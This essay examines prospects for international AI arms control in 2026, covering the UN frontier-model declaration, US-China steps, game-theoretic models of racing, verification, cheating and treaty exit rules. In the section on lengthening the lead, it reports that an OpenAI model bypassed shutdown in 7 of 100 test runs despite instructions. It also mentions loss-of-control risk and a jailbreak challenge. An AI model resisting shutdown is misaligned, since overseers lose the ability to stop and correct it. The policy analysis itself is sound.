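At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In July, China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. That September, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign backed by Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). That deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have not reached such an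 agreement.

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, Finland and Norway launched the declaration in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, called for mandatory tests before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed "capability thresholds". Those thresholds are hazard-based, but crossing one would lead to a meeting rather than a halt. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China joined.

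The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The day after that, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. But he wanted each country to use its own laws at once to license developers, halt the most dangerous work and bar non-compliant companies from its market.

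Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington the same week. He said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Yet Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House that day (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). On 26 September the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents, an AI dialogue and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

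In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

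| Step in 2026 | What it addresses | Are the US and China both involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration on frontier models, 21 September | The technology | Neither is |
| Incident channel and AI dialogue, 26 September | Probably the technology, but "incident" has no public definition | Yes |
| Memorandum on military crises, 26 September | Military conduct in general | Yes |
| Exchange of testing methods, 10 November | The technology | Yes |
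| "Minimum guardrails", 19 November | Unknown | Yes |
| Human involvement in major military operations, 20 November | Military use | Yes, by Bessent's account |

None of these steps mentions terrorists or other hostile third parties, although Hendrycks and colleagues expected cooperation against them to be easier. The incident channel might help if one government used it to report a stolen model. The US-Chinese steps on the technology itself involve sharing information, not limiting what anyone builds. The only clear restriction is in the understanding on military operations, and it applies to how AI is used.

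### What each state expects from winning

Whether rivals can go further depends partly on what each expects to happen if it wins the race. Suppose states A and B each choose between racing to build superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans) and holding back. The table shows how A would score each outcome under two beliefs. Higher scores are better, and B's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

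| Outcome | Both states fear only falling behind | Both states think the race is disastrous even for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 2 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

If the states fear only falling behind, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing gives A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and score 1, though both would prefer 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

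The scores for states that also fear winning come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). With these scores, A still races if B does, but if B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Neither state wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so mutual restraint can last if each can check that the other is complying.

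Katzke and Futerman reach this result by accepting, for the sake of argument, the usual reason for racing: the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They think this assumption implies three dangers:

- **War.** To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. The builder could avoid this risk only if rivals didn't understand the project, didn't know how far it had got, or expected to win the race themselves.
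- **Loss of control.** If AI improved slowly, other states would keep up. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires very fast improvement, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country, so an American victory could end American democracy.

A state doesn't have to be certain that its rival is complying. If state A thinks state B will hold back with probability *p*, A expects a score of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be sufficient.

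This conclusion depends heavily on the scores. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, perhaps because it means giving up valuable technology, A needs to be more than 50% confident. If it is worth 10 but A expects that holding back alone would leave it permanently at B's mercy, and scores that outcome at −20, A needs to be more than about 72% confident. A government that feared this would want much better inspections than the original scores suggest.

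Another of their examples shows what inspections have to achieve. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Suppose it also considers China building one as bad as losing control of its own. The United States would then build one, but it would hold back if inspections convinced it that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

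The dispute over hazard and intent is therefore partly about which set of scores is right. People who think AI is dangerous mainly in the wrong hands expect a good result if the right country wins, so they see a prisoner's dilemma. People who think nobody can control the technology see a trust dilemma, because good intentions would not protect the winner. Evidence about loss of control, such as the break-ins of 2026, could thus make a treaty more feasible as well as more necessary.

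But it has to convince both governments. If B fears only falling behind, it will race whatever A does, and A will then race too, because racing gives it 1 instead of 0. Trump has called the existential threat from AI a hoax. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, again called for human control of AI, but we cannot tell from a speech what China would give up. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the September summit that each country saw the other as the problem.

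Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military systems look alike and both will be widely used. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to control because it would need unusually large data centres and no economy would yet depend on it. This distinction looks weaker than it did in 2024, because companies that hope to build superintelligence also sell the models they develop along the way. Stopping the project would therefore affect products that customers already use.

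### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think China wants AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. The second is that China is behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. Dodge and Hochberg compare China to Germany, which violated the Treaty of Versailles, and to the Soviet Union. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies.

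They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". (According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section that contains this argument.) This is a good objection to checking what people use a model for, but it matters much less if inspectors only count chips and look for large training runs.

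Dodge and Hochberg's alternative is to deny China and its allies chips, rented computing, software and talent. Governments would have to track chips, including those already sold, and could use the same tracking to verify a treaty. If smugglers can defeat it, both policies would be less effective. Dodge and Hochberg describe current enforcement as leaky, and cite a case in which Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

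The history of strategic arms treaties partly supports their suspicion. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. American satellites found it in 1983, before it was working. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Russia later developed a cruise missile that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles prohibited, and the United States left that treaty in 2019.

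Yet the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the 1987 treaty. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, they carried out more than 300 on-site inspections. Such treaties can be worth having even if one side sometimes cheats, provided the other finds out before the cheating changes the balance of power. Detection was not enough to enforce the Treaty of Versailles, because other governments knew about Germany's violations and did not stop them.

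States would have less time to respond to a violation of an AI agreement. The Krasnoyarsk radar took years to build, whereas a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could train a model above Scher and colleagues' ceiling in about a month, so inspectors would have to find undeclared chips before anyone used them. The arms control record is also mostly American and Russian. China declined to join the two countries' nuclear arms talks in 2020, so its behaviour under a comparable treaty is unknown.

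Some proposals try to reduce the need for trust. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes one in which members jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them could stop the others by withholding its key. A state that suspected cheating could then act without first convincing the others. But it could also shut down a rival's AI for unrelated reasons. Finke does not assume such a system will be available, and without one he expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

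Governments could start with steps that would do them little harm if the other side cheats. One is the incident channel, which makes sense under either set of scores. A state whose only fear is falling behind still wants to know whether an attack on its power grid came from a rival government or an escaped agent. Sending a warning does it little harm, unless the warning reveals what its best models can do.

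### Do limits work only between equals?

Another objection is that rivals accept limits only when they are about equally strong. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and the first strategic arms agreements came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up in long-range missiles. On this view, China would see a treaty now as an attempt to keep it in second place.

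Unequal powers have made agreements, however. The 1987 missile treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. But Japanese naval officers resented the smaller share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The weaker side may accept an unequal limit but later decide that it can do better without one.

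American AI models have a fairly small lead over Chinese ones, about seven months according to an estimate Finke cites. This could help negotiators, since neither country can be sure whether China will catch up.

The American government may be harder to persuade than the Chinese, because a ceiling on training would let China catch up and stay level. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty reduces this disadvantage by letting countries keep running their existing models, so the United States would keep its better ones. It would still give up the chance to extend its lead, and Dodge and Hochberg want it to extend that lead.

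### Lengthening the lead first

Dodge and Hochberg say that moving as fast as possible is the only plausible way to stay ahead. Bessent also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Someone who favours an eventual treaty could support the same policy, because a country with a lead might get better terms or use the extra time for safety research.

NATO has gained leverage this way before. In 1983 it began deploying new intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks, but four years later the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate its own intermediate-range missiles.

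Multiple-warhead missiles are a precedent against refusing limits to protect a lead. When the United States negotiated the 1972 SALT agreements, it led in putting several warheads on one missile and did not give up that lead. The Soviet Union began deploying its own within about three years, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. American planners then worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

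A country can extend its AI lead by denying its rival chips, which slows the rival without making anyone's models more dangerous. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The advantage may not last, though. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that such controls remain effective for five to ten years, and Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own.

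Going faster at home is riskier, because it means building the systems that developers might lose control of. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence fits poorly with their advice. They report that an OpenAI model bypassed a shutdown in 7 of 100 test runs despite being instructed to allow it, and they say this suggests that controlling the spread of such technology is "incredibly important". But keeping the technology from China would not help an American company that could not shut down its own system.

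### Countries that stay outside

A treaty between the United States and China would leave other countries free to build what it prohibited. Finke imagines an agreement among China and NATO members, with a few less advanced countries outside it. He expects members to press the others to join, since a dangerous system would threaten everyone.

The members' best tool would be to refuse advanced chips to any government that did not accept inspections, as Belfield proposes. This would be much less effective against a country that already had many chips or needed fewer because of better algorithms.

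Scher and colleagues would permit military strikes as a last resort. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need strong enforcement. They say that if leaders understood how dangerous a race was, fear of the resulting conflict might be enough. This argument works best for well-informed governments that share Katzke and Futerman's view of the danger. A government that did not believe people could lose control of AI, or that expected to lose power anyway, might take the risk.

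Strikes can also make a secret programme more likely. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then pursued a larger weapons programme in secret. A large data centre is easy to find and destroy, but an attack on one would give other governments a reason to spread their chips among many smaller sites.

### What states would give up

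Members of an agreement also give up the benefits AI would otherwise have brought them. Suppose unrestricted AI would raise a country's economic growth from 2% to 5% a year. If a treaty prevented this for five years, the economy would end up about 13% smaller than without the treaty. People would also die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure.

These losses reduce the value of mutual restraint, so a state needs more confidence in its rival before it holds back. They also give companies and voters a reason to oppose the treaty even if the rival complies. A government might still think a smaller economy is worth accepting if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but it would not if it puts the chance near zero.

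The size of the loss depends on the treaty. As Finke points out, if a treaty limited only training compute, legal models would keep improving, which makes such a limit easier to accept but less protective. Scher and colleagues' draft also restricts research, so states would give up more of the benefits under it.

States could compensate one another for some of what they give up under an agreement. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), issued in July by an assembly that included Nobel laureates and published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls for "benefit-sharing mechanisms." The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. For AI, members might share medical discoveries or access to approved models. This would appeal most to countries that could not have built such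 models themselves and least to the two states whose restraint matters most.

### Relaxing or leaving the agreement

Because the benefits are large, most proposals expect the restrictions to end eventually. Finke surveyed the exit rules of eight earlier agreements, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one. None set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The rules mainly covered members that wanted to leave before then.

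| Agreement | Notice a member must give | Members that have left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea, though many members do not recognize its exit |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States |
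| Ozone convention and protocol, 1985 and 1987 | One year, after the first four | None |
| START, 1991 | Six months | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | One year, after the first three | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year | None |

An AI agreement needs a way to decide when the danger has fallen. One test Finke considers is to relax the limits after a period without serious incidents, which would be easy to check. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose, and a period without incidents under the limits would not show that AI was safe without them. The number of incidents would also reflect crime as much as how well AI is controlled. A database Finke cites counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

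Finke thinks progress in safety research and in society's defences would be the most accurate test, but that test is hard to turn into a rule. For example, states might require a model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful answers. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A panel of experts could weigh such results, but governments might disagree with the panel about how much risk to accept.

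Finke therefore recommends setting limits first and agreeing later on how to relax them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Under the ozone treaties, by contrast, states first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke thinks AI is developing too quickly to leave the limits until later.

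The five-year term might make the agreement easier to sign, but it favors anyone who wants the limits to end. If members disagree about whether AI has become safe enough, the limits lapse unless they agree to extend them. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would instead continue until there was strong evidence of safety. Finke also warns that developers who expect a time limit to expire can prepare to expand as soon as it does.

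Under Finke's plan, a member could leave early on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He based that period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has just obtained enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Finke would omit the exit clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI.

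The same clause would help a member that only wanted to resume the race. It could claim extraordinary events, build data centres during the notice period and be ready to train a prohibited model when the four months ended. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a departing member would have to give a year's notice and would lose its large chip clusters. These stricter terms would protect the remaining members better, but a government that feared being trapped might refuse to sign.
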